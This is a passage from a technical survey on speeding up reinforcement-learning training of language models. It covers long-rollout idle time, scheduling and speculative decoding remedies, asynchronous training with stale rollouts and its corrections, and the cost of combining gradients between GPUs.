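|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 32 H800 GPUs | 72% |
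| Qwen2.5-14B, code | 32 H800 GPUs | 66% |
| Moonlight, mathematics | 32 H800 GPUs | 84% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, images and text | 128 H800 GPUs | 63% |
| Kimi K2, mathematics | 256 H800 GPUs | 87% |

The share is smaller when answers are short. Zhou and colleagues measured 30–40% in parts of a video-understanding task, where answers averaged 167 tokens.

In the Qwen2.5-14B runs, each round had 1,024 answers. Three-quarters of them were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the 16,000-token limit.

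Qin and colleagues found that the last 10% of answers to finish could take up to half of the rollout time. In one round of the Qwen2-VL-72B run, groups of GPUs were idle for an average of 1,580 seconds, or 37% of the rollout time, so the whole rollout stage took about 71 minutes. The longest answer allowed was 40,960 tokens, which would take less than seven minutes to generate at 100 tokens a second. A model of this size is probably slower than that when it generates many answers at once, but the time needed to generate the longest answer one token after another is unlikely to explain most of the 71 minutes.

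Memory was a large part of the problem. A GPU stores intermediate results for every token of an unfinished answer, so long answers use more and more memory. When memory runs out, the software removes some answers from the GPU and recomputes their stored results later. This happened 13,686 times in that round. Many slow answers also started late. The last 5% to finish had started, on average, 42% of the way through the round.

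Agents are language models that use tools such as web search or a program that runs code. Their rollouts vary in the amount of text and in the number and length of tool calls. In *HEDDLE*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that the slowest agent rollout took more than four times as long as the median one.

### More GPUs can make a stage slower

Zhou and colleagues tested strong scaling on Nvidia A800 GPUs, and none of their four tasks scaled well. In a search task with a 7-billion-weight model, the rollout stage took 492 seconds on 64 GPUs and 586 seconds on 128, an increase of 19% that required 2.4 times as many GPU-hours.

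They attribute this slowdown to communication. The model's weights were spread over several GPUs, which had to exchange intermediate results, especially while processing the prompts and search results. Adding GPUs increased the total amount of communication, and the software didn't run it at the same time as other work. Long answers probably didn't cause the slowdown, since the average output in this task was only 49 tokens.

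The training stage of a mathematics task lost more efficiency. With a 32-billion-weight model, it took 301 seconds on 32 GPUs and 449 seconds on 128, so the larger run used about six times as many GPU-hours. Zhou and colleagues again attribute this to communication, which they say became the bottleneck at that scale. They list idle time during rollouts as a separate reason the whole system scales poorly. In a 32-GPU run, one GPU was completely idle while another was still generating a long answer.

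These measurements are strong evidence that adding GPUs to an existing setup can slow it down. The team used one software framework and did not isolate each cause, so the measurements don't show that every system would get slower at 128 GPUs. A different way of dividing the model might have scaled better. Still, the team limited its runs with 235-billion-weight models to 128 and 256 GPUs because of poor scaling.

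### Remedies that keep training synchronous

Developers can avoid the wait by letting the learner use rollouts from older policies, but several methods reduce it while keeping training synchronous. Some shorten the longest rollout or start it sooner, while others only make better use of the GPUs that would otherwise sit idle. *BubbleSpec* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the newest methods.

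| Method | Test hardware | Measured gain | Effect on the longest rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers in separate rounds, Gao and colleagues | 16–64 H800s | Training 1.30–2.21 times as fast | None, but fewer rounds wait for one |
| Training on finished answers early, Gao and colleagues | 16 H800s | Long rounds 1.08 times as fast | None; fills idle time |
| Length prediction, Qin and colleagues | 32–256 H800s | Rollout throughput up 4–10% | Starts sooner |
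| Drafting tokens in idle time, Xu and colleagues | 8 Nvidia GPUs | Rollout throughput up to 1.8 times as high | Needs fewer sequential steps |
| More GPUs for long rollouts, Zhang and colleagues | 64 Hopper GPUs | Rollout throughput 1.1–1.3 times as high | Takes less time per token |
| Priority for long agent rollouts, Zhang and colleagues | 64 Hopper GPUs | Rollouts 1.1–1.26 times as fast | Spends less time in queues |

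The gains were measured against different baselines, so they can't simply be multiplied together. Raising rollout throughput by some factor also shortens training by less than that factor, because scoring and updates take time too.

### Putting long answers in separate rounds

RollPacker uses tail batching, which makes most rounds short and collects the slow prompts in an occasional long round. A normal round in its tests had 128 prompts with 8 answers each. In a short round, the software starts 160 prompts with 10 answers each. It keeps the first 128 prompts to finish, with the first 8 answers to each, and stops everything else. Prompts that didn't finish go into a queue. Once the queue holds 128 prompts, the software runs them in a long round and waits for every answer.

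In one test, each long round followed four short ones, whose longest answers were up to 8.9 times shorter than usual. If five ordinary rounds each waited 640 seconds for their longest answer, they would take 3,200 seconds. Four short rounds of 72 seconds and one long round of 640 seconds would take 928 seconds. This is a best case because the calculation ignores all other work.

Tail batching helped most when answers could be long. With it, training a 7-billion-weight model with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer was 1.30 times as fast as with veRL, the open-source software described in *HybridFlow*. For a 32-billion-weight model with a limit of 32,000 tokens, training was 2.21 times as fast. Adding all of RollPacker's other improvements raised these figures to 2.03 and 2.56.

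The main drawback is discarded work. A short round starts 1,600 answers but keeps only 1,024, and the policy has to start over on the queued prompts. Running more answers at once also uses more memory. In a test with an 8-billion-weight model, the software interrupted answers up to 1.79 times as often in short rounds as in long ones.

Researchers disagree about whether this still counts as synchronous training. Every answer comes from the current policy, and Gao and colleagues argue that the method only changes the order of the training examples. Qin and colleagues call it "non-strictly synchronous" because it moves slow prompts to later rounds. Keeping the first 8 of 10 answers could also introduce bias, since it favors short answers even for prompts that stay in the round. In Gao and colleagues' tests, however, validation scores were nearly the same as with ordinary training at all three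 model sizes, so the bias was probably small in those runs. It might matter more on tasks where the slowest answers are much better than the rest.

RollPacker also uses idle GPUs during long rounds. When enough answers are complete, it can move half the GPUs to computing gradients while the others finish writing. It doesn't change the policy until all the answers are ready, so the result is mathematically the same as in ordinary synchronous training. In a test with the 7-billion-weight model, this shortened a long round by only about 7%, because the longest answer still took as long to write.

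### Starting the longest answers first

If long answers start late, the round lasts longer than it needs to. Suppose two GPUs must generate four answers, one of which takes six minutes and the others two minutes each. If the long answer starts first, one GPU generates it while the other generates the three short ones, and both finish after six minutes. If both GPUs start with short answers, the long one can't start until minute two, and the round takes eight minutes.

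The software doesn't know in advance which answers will be long, but answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, as Zhou and colleagues also observed in their image task. Seer therefore runs one answer to each prompt first, as a probe to estimate how long the others will be. If the probe is still running, the remaining answers to that prompt will probably be long too, so Seer gives them priority. It updates the estimates as more answers finish.

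Seer also divides every answer into short chunks. After each chunk, it can move the answer to a less busy group of GPUs, which helps prevent memory from running out. The machines share a store of intermediate results in main memory and on solid-state drives, so the new group doesn't have to recompute the answer so far. This needs fast connections between machines and a lot of storage.

For Qwen2-VL-72B on 128 H800s, the chunks alone raised rollout throughput to 1.42 times the baseline, and adding length prediction raised it to 1.56 times. With these predictions, the scheduler achieved 96% of the throughput of one that knew every length in advance. Adding a third method, guessing tokens ahead, raised throughput to 2.04 times the baseline.

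Across its three models, the full system raised rollout throughput by 44–104% and cut the time spent on the last 10% of answers by 72–94%. The gain for a whole training step is smaller because rollouts are only part of the step. They took 63% of a step for Qwen2-VL-72B, so making them 2.04 times as fast would make the step about 1.47 times as fast, if nothing else changed.

### Guessing tokens ahead

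Scheduling can remove delays before and during a long answer, but the answer still takes the same number of sequential steps. Speculative decoding, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, reduces that number by guessing several tokens ahead. The model checks the guesses in one pass and keeps the correct ones up to the first mistake.

Seer takes its guesses from other answers to the same prompt, which often contain similar phrases and calculations. In a simulation with 20 prompts, each pass produced an average of 2.53 tokens when 15 other answers were available, compared with 1.70 when the guesses came only from the answer's own earlier text. At 2.53 tokens per pass, the 64,000-token answer would take about 253 seconds instead of 640 if the model still made 100 passes a second.

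This method suits the end of a round, when few answers are still running and the GPUs have spare capacity to check guesses. By then, other answers to the same prompt have often finished, which improves the guesses. The GPUs are busier at the start of a round, and checking too many guesses can slow them down. Seer therefore adjusts the number of guesses as the round proceeds.

BubbleSpec gets its guesses from idle GPUs. When a GPU finishes its share of a round, it starts answering the next round's prompts with the current policy. After the update, the new policy uses these unfinished answers as guesses, not as training data. It accepts each guessed token with the probability it assigns to that token, such as 70%, and otherwise chooses among the remaining tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The resulting answers therefore have exactly the same distribution as if the new policy had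 written them without guesses.

Xu and colleagues express the fraction of generation time saved as

1 − (1 − α)(1 + μ)

where α is the fraction of steps that guessing removes and μ is the fractional increase in the time each remaining step takes. If guessing halves the number of steps but makes each one 10% slower, it saves 45% of the time, which means 1.8 times the throughput. If each step took twice as long, the gain would disappear. Xu and colleagues rewrote part of the software that runs the model because checking guesses was slowing it down. In one test, the standard version raised the time for a key calculation from 0.37 to 0.98 milliseconds, while theirs took 0.38.

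BubbleSpec removed about half the steps and raised rollout throughput by up to 1.8 times on models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights. It uses otherwise idle GPU time to shorten rollouts in the next round, including long ones. The longest answers may benefit less than average, because the idle GPUs may not have time to draft the later parts. All tests used a single machine with eight GPUs, so the gain on a large cluster is uncertain.

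### Using more GPUs for one answer

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer of a model across several GPUs. This can reduce the time per token, but the GPUs have to exchange results at every layer. A group of eight GPUs therefore doesn't generate one answer eight times as fast, and it usually generates fewer tokens in total than eight separate copies of the model would. Any fixed group size is a compromise, because separate copies are better while many short answers are being generated and larger groups are better for the last few long ones.

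RollPacker uses adaptive tensor parallelism, which changes the number of GPUs per copy of the model between rounds to suit the answers. In one test with a 14-billion-weight model on 16 H800s, the length limit rose from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and RollPacker moved from one GPU per copy to two and then four. Rollouts were 1.9 times as fast on average as with one GPU per copy throughout. But in the full system, this feature improved training speed by less than 2%, probably because the starting settings already suited the task.

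HEDDLE, from researchers at Peking University, sends rollouts predicted to be long to larger groups of GPUs and short ones to smaller groups within the same round. With Qwen3-14B, this gave 1.1 to 1.3 times the throughput of always using either one or eight GPUs per copy of the model.

The two teams differ on whether larger groups help with long answers. Gao and colleagues found that communication outweighed the benefit in long rounds, while Zhang and colleagues found that larger groups reduced the time per token. Gao and colleagues tested a smaller model, which has less arithmetic to divide, and used H800s, which have slower connections than the GPUs in HEDDLE's cluster. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

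### Scheduling agents that use tools

HEDDLE treats the length of a round as the longest total time of any rollout:

round time = longest of (time in queues + tokens × time per token × slowdown from sharing + time in tools)

Sharing a GPU slows rollouts because each token takes longer when the GPU is generating many answers at once. Zhang and colleagues found that existing software also makes agents wait longer than necessary. It treats every tool call as the end of a request, so an agent goes to the back of the queue each time it returns with a result. Rollouts with many tool calls queue many times, and these are often the ones that already take longest.

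An agent's rollout length is harder to predict than the length of an ordinary answer. Two attempts at the same programming problem may start with similar code, but one can pass its tests immediately while the other needs several rounds of corrections. HEDDLE therefore uses a small language model to predict the remaining length after every step. The rollouts predicted to be longest go first and can interrupt shorter ones. HEDDLE also places long rollouts on less crowded GPUs and moves them if the prediction changes. In separate tests with Qwen3-14B, better placement raised throughput by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

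With all its methods, HEDDLE had 1.4 to 2.3 times the rollout throughput of veRL on coding, search and mathematics tasks, using models with 8 to 32 billion weights. A prediction took only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and moving a rollout only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, and both could usually happen while the agent waited for a tool.

None of this makes tool calls faster. The average call in these tests took less than 1.5 seconds, so writing tokens was the main delay. In tasks where an agent waits hours for an experiment or a long program to finish, that wait would determine how long the round takes.

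## Learning from rollouts made by older versions of the policy

In synchronous training, one slow rollout can leave a whole cluster of GPUs idle. Asynchronous training avoids this by running generation and updates on separate GPUs. The actors generate rollouts continuously, and the learner starts an update as soon as it has enough finished rollouts for a batch. An agent that spends an hour on a tool call then delays only its own rollout. However, rollouts are usually stale by the time the learner trains on them, because it has updated the policy since they were generated.

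### How a long rollout becomes stale

Suppose a policy generates 100 tokens a second and the learner finishes an update every two minutes. Just after an update, version 50 of the policy starts a 64,000-token answer, which takes 640 seconds. In that time the learner makes five updates and reaches version 55. The answer waits another 80 seconds, until the learner reaches version 56 and begins its next batch. If version 50 generated the whole answer, the answer is six updates old when the learner uses it.

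Some systems change the weights while an answer is in progress. *AREAL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, usually written AReaL, that interrupts all unfinished answers after an update, loads the new weights and continues from the same token. In the example, versions 50 to 54 would each write 12,000 tokens and version 55 the last 4,000. At training time, the first tokens would be six updates old and the last would be one update old, with an average of 3.8. The data is fresher, but after every interruption the GPUs have to recompute their stored results for the text so far, which takes longer as answers grow.

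*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the version that starts a rollout also finish it. All 64,000 tokens in the example would then be six updates old. The system, built at the Chinese company Meituan, keeps several versions of the policy running on different GPUs and moves GPUs to the newest version as older rollouts finish. It also limits how many versions can be active and can't retire the oldest until all of that version's rollouts are finished, so an exceptionally slow rollout can still eventually hold up the system.

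The two teams disagree about answers whose tokens come from several versions of the policy. Hu and colleagues warn that such answers depart from the standard theory and may harm learning. Fu and colleagues prove that each one is equivalent to an answer from a single policy that uses each version's probabilities in turn. The learner can therefore correct for the mixture if it has the probability of each token at the time the actor generated it. The proof doesn't show that the policy learns as well from these answers as from those generated entirely by its current version.

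Finished rollouts also become more stale while they wait in the queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates this staleness from the staleness that builds up during generation. With mid-answer weight changes, the example has 2.8 updates of staleness from generation and 1 from the queue. If actors produce rollouts faster than the learner can use them, the queue grows and the rollouts get older, but the learner doesn't get any faster.

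AReaL prevents a long queue by limiting how many rollouts the actors may start:

rollouts started ≤ (updates made + staleness limit + 1) × batch size

With batches of 1,000 rollouts and a staleness limit of 4, the actors can have started at most 15,000 rollouts after ten updates. The learner has used 10,000 of them, so no more than 5,000 are in progress or waiting to be used. With a limit of 0, the actors can start only the next batch, which makes training synchronous again.

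### Importance sampling

Stale rollouts contain too many of the actions that the old policy preferred. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The old policy chose A 20% of the time, and the current policy would choose it 50% of the time. Out of 100 old rollouts, about 20 contain A and 80 contain B. The learner can correct for this by multiplying each rollout's contribution to the gradient by the importance-sampling ratio:

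ratio = probability under the current policy ÷ probability under the policy that produced the rollout

The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 for A and 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 for B. Weighted by these ratios, the 20 rollouts with A count as 50 and the 80 with B also count as 50, which is the split the current policy would produce on average.

This correction is right on average but can be very noisy, because a few rollouts may receive very large weights. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the old policy was equally likely to choose either of two tokens at every position, and the current policy gives one of them 55% and the other 45%, each token multiplies the ratio by 1.1 or 0.9. The average ratio stays at 1, but the average of its square grows by a factor of (1.21 + 0.81) ÷ 2 = 1.01 with each token, so the variance of the ratio for an answer of T tokens is 1.01ᵀ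 − 1. If the learner makes more updates and the probabilities move to 60% and 40%, the variance becomes 1.04ᵀ − 1.

The table also shows roughly how many fresh rollouts 1,000 stale ones are worth, using the common approximation of 1,000 ÷ (1 + variance).

| Tokens in the answer | Variance at 55/45 | Worth in fresh rollouts | Variance at 60/40 | Worth in fresh rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 905 | 0.48 | 676 |
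| 100 | 1.7 | 370 | 50 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | Less than 1 | 10¹⁷ | Less than 1 |

Real policies change less than this at most positions, because they give many tokens a probability close to 1, but their answers can be far longer than 1,000 tokens. *Stable Asynchrony*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, reports the same problem in language-model training, where stale rollouts produced extreme ratios and a small fraction of samples dominated the updates.

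PPO and GRPO normally use a separate ratio for each token instead of the product for the whole answer, which greatly reduces the noise. But each token's ratio leaves out how much more or less likely the current policy is than the older one to produce the tokens before it, so the correction is incomplete.

### Clipping and V-trace

PPO limits the effect of the ratio by clipping it, often to between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token comes from a good answer and the policy already makes it more than 1.2 times as likely as before, PPO stops increasing its probability. If the token comes from a bad answer, PPO stops decreasing its probability once the ratio is below 0.8. Standard clipping doesn't remove every extreme value, because a token from a bad answer can still have a ratio of 5 and count at full weight.

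Clipping also discards information. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how quickly GRPO-like methods converge. The limit gets worse when large ratios increase the average squared size of the estimated gradient, or when clipping increases the squared bias. As rollouts become staler, more ratios cross the clipping threshold and the bias grows. Raising the threshold reduces the bias but lets in more noise.

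He and colleagues' method, GMC-GRPO, caps the average ratio of all the answers to one prompt instead of each ratio. Suppose four answers have ratios of 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and 2.0, and the cap is 1.2. Capping each ratio separately would lower the last one, but GMC-GRPO leaves all four unchanged because their average is 1.0. If the last ratio were 4.0, the average would be 1.5, and the method would multiply all four by 0.8. The answers would keep their relative weights, so the direction of their combined gradient wouldn't change. In the researchers' tests on Qwen3 models, GMC-GRPO performed best among the methods that remained stable with long delays.

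Stale data causes another difficulty for PPO, because the clipping range is centered on the policy that produced the rollout. Suppose a token from a good answer had a probability of 0.50 when an actor chose it, and later updates have raised this to 0.65. The ratio is already 1.3, so PPO ignores the token before the new update has even begun. AReaL uses decoupled PPO, which Hilton and colleagues introduced for games. It splits the ratio into two factors:

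current ÷ old = (recent ÷ old) × (current ÷ recent)

The recent policy is the policy just before the update. The first factor, 1.3 here, corrects for the age of the data. PPO clips only the second factor, which starts at 1, so the learner can still use the token. AReaL uses the latest weights as the recent policy instead of Hilton and colleagues' moving average, which would take too many resources to maintain for a large language model.

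IMPALA sends experience from many actors to a central learner and corrects for staleness with V-trace. This method applies importance sampling to the estimates of future reward that the learner uses to judge each move. At every step, the learner compares its estimate with what happened next. V-trace multiplies each difference by the importance-sampling ratios of the moves up to and including that step, then adds the results to the original estimate. It caps every ratio, normally at 1.

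Suppose three moves have ratios of 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and the third turns out 10 points better than the learner expected. The capped ratios are 1, 0.5 and 1, so V-trace adds 5 points to the estimate for the first position. Without the caps it would add 7.5. (Both figures leave out the discount that makes later rewards count for less.) Since no capped ratio exceeds 1, their product can't exceed 1 either, however many moves it covers. The caps make the estimates less noisy, but the estimates then describe a policy somewhere between the old one and the current one.

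### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which defeated the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, was an early large-scale test of staleness (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Training took ten months and eventually used 1,536 GPUs for updates alone. The team later repeated the training in two months, with 512 GPUs for updates, another 512 to choose moves, and 51,200 CPUs to run the game.

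A game could last up to two hours, so a learner that waited for complete games from its newest policy could make only one update every two hours. The team ran actors and learner asynchronously from early on, but at first the actors sent only complete games. This experience was several hours and thousands of updates old when it reached the learner, and its gradients were often useless or harmful. In the final system, actors sent experience after about 30 seconds of play and fetched new weights about once a minute.

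The team tested these choices on a setup one-eighth the size of the repeat run. The learner published a new version of the policy after every 32 updates. Letting rollouts fall another eight or so versions behind slowed learning significantly, even though the learner published eight versions in only a few minutes. The final system therefore aimed to keep rollouts no more than one version behind.

Training on each sample two or three times also made learning take about twice as long, and using each sample eight times could prevent the policy from becoming competent. A developer with too few actors to keep the learner busy therefore can't make up for it by reusing rollouts, at least with this method.

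Increasing the batch from about 123,000 steps to 983,000 made training about 2.5 times as fast. If the hardware also grew eightfold, the parallel efficiency was about 31%. The gain was larger at the higher of the two skill levels measured, as McCandlish and colleagues' noise scale predicts. Both levels came early in training, so the tests don't show how much time a large batch saved over the whole run.

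Staleness also complicates scaling tests, because in systems like IMPALA it depends on how fast the actors and the learner run. Huang and colleagues showed in *Cleanba* that such systems can learn differently on different hardware even with identical learning settings, since a faster GPU or a busier CPU changes how old the rollouts are. Cleanba avoids this by fixing the order of events. The actors play with one version of the policy while the learner trains on rollouts from the version before it, and whichever finishes first waits for the other. Hardware speed then affects the training time but not the staleness.

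### Speed-ups for language models

The measurements of AReaL are unusually complete. Fu and colleagues trained models on mathematics and programming problems with Nvidia H800 GPUs, using three-quarters of them for generation and a quarter for updates. They compared AReaL with veRL and a synchronous version of AReaL. For each model, all runs used the same number of GPUs and training steps.

| Model and task | GPUs | veRL, hours | Synchronous AReaL, hours | AReaL, hours | Speed-up over veRL | Speed-up over synchronous AReaL |
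|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, mathematics | 128 | 33.6 | 41.0 | 14.8 | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| 7 billion, mathematics | 192 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 | 2.05 | 2.27 |
| 14 billion, code | 256 | 44.4 | 48.8 | 21.9 | 2.03 | 2.23 |
| 32 billion, code | 384 | 46.4 | 51.1 | 31.1 | 1.49 | 1.64 |

AReaL's headline speed-up of 2.77 is over its own synchronous version, on the smallest model. That version was slower than veRL. On the largest model, AReaL was only 1.49 times as fast as veRL. The models also differ in task, number of GPUs and staleness limit, so we can't tell from the table which of these differences reduced the gain.

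These figures are closer to time-to-target than to plain throughput because the policies ended up about equally good. For example, the 32-billion-weight model scored 61.0% with AReaL and 61.2% with the synchronous version. However, the team estimated veRL's hours from its measured throughput instead of timing complete runs.

Fu and colleagues also varied the staleness limit for the smallest model. The scores below are for the 2024 AIME, after 250 training steps.

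| Staleness limit, in training steps | Throughput, thousand tokens a second | Score with standard PPO | Score with decoupled PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129 | 42.0% | – |
| 1 | 269 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 357 | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 357 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 372 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 382 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| None | 397 | 34.0% | 36.9% |

Allowing one step of staleness doubled throughput. Raising the limit from 2 to 16 increased throughput by only another 7%, and the score fell by three percentage points even with decoupled PPO. Standard PPO did worse at a limit of 4 than at 16, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs, but it clearly handled old data less well than decoupled PPO. A moderate limit gave nearly all of the speed here with little loss of quality.

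Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, a report on the system ROLL Flash from Alibaba, give a formula that explains why the gain levels off. If the system divides its GPUs ideally between generation and updates, the time for one training step is at most

shared work + longest rollout ÷ (staleness limit + 1)

"Shared work" is the time all the generation and updates would take if they kept every GPU busy. If the shared work takes 10 minutes and the longest rollout takes 12, the limit on the step time is 22 minutes for synchronous training, and 16, 14 and 11.3 minutes for asynchronous training with staleness limits of 1, 2 and 8. The step time can't fall below 10 minutes however old the rollouts are, so in this example asynchronous training is at most 2.2 times as fast. More GPUs shorten the shared work, which makes the longest rollout a bigger part of a synchronous step and increases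 the advantage of asynchronous training.

The measurements for ROLL Flash fit this pattern. On 128 GPUs, it trained an 8-billion-weight model with 2.12 times the throughput of synchronous training. Lu and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 2.24 times on problems with checkable answers and, for agents, 2.72 times on simulated household tasks and 1.81 times on software engineering. They also found that a small staleness limit was often enough for nearly the full gain. veRL also has an asynchronous mode, and its *Recipe* reports a speed-up of 2.35 to 2.67 times for a 7-billion-weight model on 128 GPUs.

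DORA's reported speed-up depends heavily on what is measured. In tests against synchronous training, Hu and colleagues report up to 8.2 times the speed for the rollout stage but up to 2.12 times for the whole process. If rollouts take 60% of a step and become 8.2 times as fast, the whole step becomes only 2.1 times as fast. Meituan also used DORA on thousands of accelerators to train a model with about 500 billion weights. The reported speed-up of up to 6.2 times in that run is for the rollout stage alone.

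The ROLL Flash and DORA teams report gains in throughput and give separate evidence that their policies learned about as well as in synchronous training. In their PACE experiments, Li and colleagues at ByteDance measured progress against time directly. When they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, higher staleness limits slowed early learning, most of all at a limit of 8. Asynchronous training produced rollouts faster, but the policy learned less from them.

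When the queue of finished rollouts is too long, PACE (Pool-Aware Control of Effective Staleness) discards some of them, mainly those that have waited longest. If 1,500 are waiting and the target is 1,000, it aims to reject a third. It is less strict about staleness that builds up while a rollout is being generated, if the newer policy still gives the text a similar probability, because rejecting every slow rollout would remove many of the hardest problems.

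Discarding finished work wastes GPU time, but the policy improved faster with PACE. After the same amount of time, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 18.7% higher than with unfiltered asynchronous training. PACE matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time, making it about 1.9 times as fast if both used the same number of GPUs.

### How much staleness is safe

*Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, a survey on a personal website, reports that nearly all leading developers of open-weight models now use asynchronous training, and that its throughput is two to three times that of synchronous training. Chip maker AMD still recommends synchronous training for small clusters, for answers of similar length, and for developers who need easy debugging or comparable runs. Those developers can use Seer and BubbleSpec, which shorten the wait without allowing stale rollouts.

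In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) show that training on old rollouts can collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO, using rollouts that were 0, 8, 16 or 32 updates old, and kept all other settings the same. Training was stable with fresh rollouts. Reward and accuracy collapsed after about 220 steps at a lag of 8, about 150 at a lag of 16 and about 130 at a lag of 32, and none of these three runs recovered.

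The team traced the collapse to the directions of successive gradients. In synchronous training, each gradient was nearly at right angles to the last, so the updates changed the policy in different ways, whereas with stale rollouts, successive gradients often lay along the same line. Old rollouts don't show the effect of the most recent updates, so the learner can repeat a change it has already made and overshoot. At a lag of 8, the gradients became strongly aligned around step 180, well before the collapse. This timing suggests that the alignment contributed to the collapse, though the alignment could also be an early symptom of another problem.

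Xu and colleagues' remedy, GAC (Gradient Alignment Control), measures how closely each gradient aligns with the previous one, on a scale where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. If the value is 0.5 and the chosen limit is 0.1, GAC shrinks the part of the gradient along the previous direction to a fifth of its size. If alignment is extreme, it skips the update. They report that this kept training stable with very stale rollouts on models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights.

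### Differences between the generating and training software

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), who developed the REINFORCE Zero method at NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact, offer a different explanation for the instability. Their paper, *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, argues that much of it comes from small numerical differences between the program that generates rollouts and the one that computes updates. Developers usually use separate programs for these two tasks, each optimized for its own work. The programs can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights.

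This makes the importance-sampling ratio wrong. If the generating program records a probability of 0.50 and the training program computes 0.52 for the same weights, the ratio is 1.04 instead of 1. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the difference comes from an update or from rounding. According to Shen and colleagues, importance sampling corrects well for the gradual changes from updates, but the errors from mismatched software fluctuate and remain after the correction.

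REINFORCE Zero makes the two programs agree, then uses importance sampling without clipping. Its developers report stable training for 20,000 updates and 2.40 times the training-step throughput of synchronous training. The synchronous baseline also used matched software, so the gain comes from overlapping the work. The 2.40 figure measures throughput, not time-to-target. The developers used lags of 2 and 8 on mathematics and 64 on agent tasks that use tools.

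A lag of 64 looks far beyond the point at which GRPO collapsed in the GAC experiments, but the tests differ in several ways.

| Experiment | Task | Lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | About 8 versions, or 256 updates | Much slower learning |
| Fu and colleagues, standard PPO | Mathematics, 1.5 billion weights | Up to 8 training steps | 35.7%, against 42.0% without staleness |
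| Fu and colleagues, decoupled PPO | Mathematics, 1.5 billion weights | Up to 8 training steps | 41.0%, against 42.0% |
| Li and colleagues, PACE experiments | Mathematics, 8 billion weights | Up to 8 updates | Slower early learning |
| Xu and colleagues, GRPO without GAC | Mathematics, 1.7 billion weights | 8 updates | Collapse after about 220 steps |
| Shen and colleagues, REINFORCE Zero | Mathematics | 2 and 8 | Stable training |
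| Shen and colleagues, REINFORCE Zero | Tool use | 64 | Policy still learned |

The lags in the table aren't directly comparable. A training step in AReaL contains several updates, and one of OpenAI's versions contained 32. Some of the figures are upper limits, while in the GAC experiments every rollout had the full lag. Update size also matters, since 64 small updates may change a policy less than 8 large ones. A short run can also end before a problem appears. Fu and colleagues stopped after 250 steps, and the lag-8 run in the GAC experiments didn't collapse until step 220.

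The closest comparison is at a lag of 8 on mathematics, where GRPO collapsed and REINFORCE Zero didn't. This supports the claim that a better-designed method can tolerate more staleness, but it doesn't show that matching the software made the difference, because the learning algorithm was different too. The fresh-rollout run in the GAC experiments was stable with otherwise identical settings, so the software mismatch alone probably didn't cause the collapses, though it may have made stale rollouts more harmful. The result at a lag of 64 is for tool use, and mathematics training may not tolerate the same lag.

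Developers also disagree about whether it is practical to make the programs match exactly. Ryabinin (2026) argues in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that an exact match would slow generation too much. He attributes the instability to a consistent bias between the programs that builds up with each training step, and cancels it by adding a term to the update. In his tests on models with up to 30 billion weights, this worked at least as well as importance sampling when the generating program used less precise numbers to save time. With stale rollouts, combining the two methods worked better than importance sampling alone.

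Shen and colleagues report a much smaller slowdown than Ryabinin expected. Exact agreement reduced rollout throughput by 8.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small loss compared with a 2.40-fold gain. The slowdown could be larger for developers who rely on low-precision numbers, since exact agreement might require them to give up some of the speed gained from low precision.

Other groups have confirmed parts of the argument. Yao, Liu and colleagues had already shown, with a 32-billion-weight model on 32 H100 GPUs, that mismatched software in effect makes synchronous training use data from a slightly different policy. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, achieved exact agreement between training and inference on Google's TPUs. They trained on fresh rollouts, so their work doesn't replicate the result at a lag of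 64, for which the evidence comes from the developers of REINFORCE Zero. An independent group could usefully repeat the GAC experiments with GRPO and matched software to see whether the collapses at lags of 8, 16 and 32 still occur.

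## Moving gradients and weights between GPUs

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a survey of sixteen open-source training libraries, reports that running rollouts and updates on separate GPUs is now the common design. In this design, the learner's GPUs have to combine their gradients at every update, and the learner has to send new weights to the actors. Both transfers are large and grow with the size of the policy, and adding GPUs does not make either smaller.

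### The cost of combining gradients

In data parallelism, every copy of the policy needs the average of all the copies' gradients. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce, and they often arrange the GPUs in a ring to do it. With N GPUs, each one cuts its gradient into N pieces and sends one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own values for that piece and passes the sum on. After N − 1 passes, each GPU holds the finished total for one piece. Another N − 1 passes bring every finished piece to every GPU.

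If the gradient takes up S bytes, each pass moves S ÷ N bytes. Let B be the bandwidth of a link in bytes per second and a its latency, the fixed delay for each message. The exchange then takes

time = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × S ÷ B + 2 × (N − 1) × a

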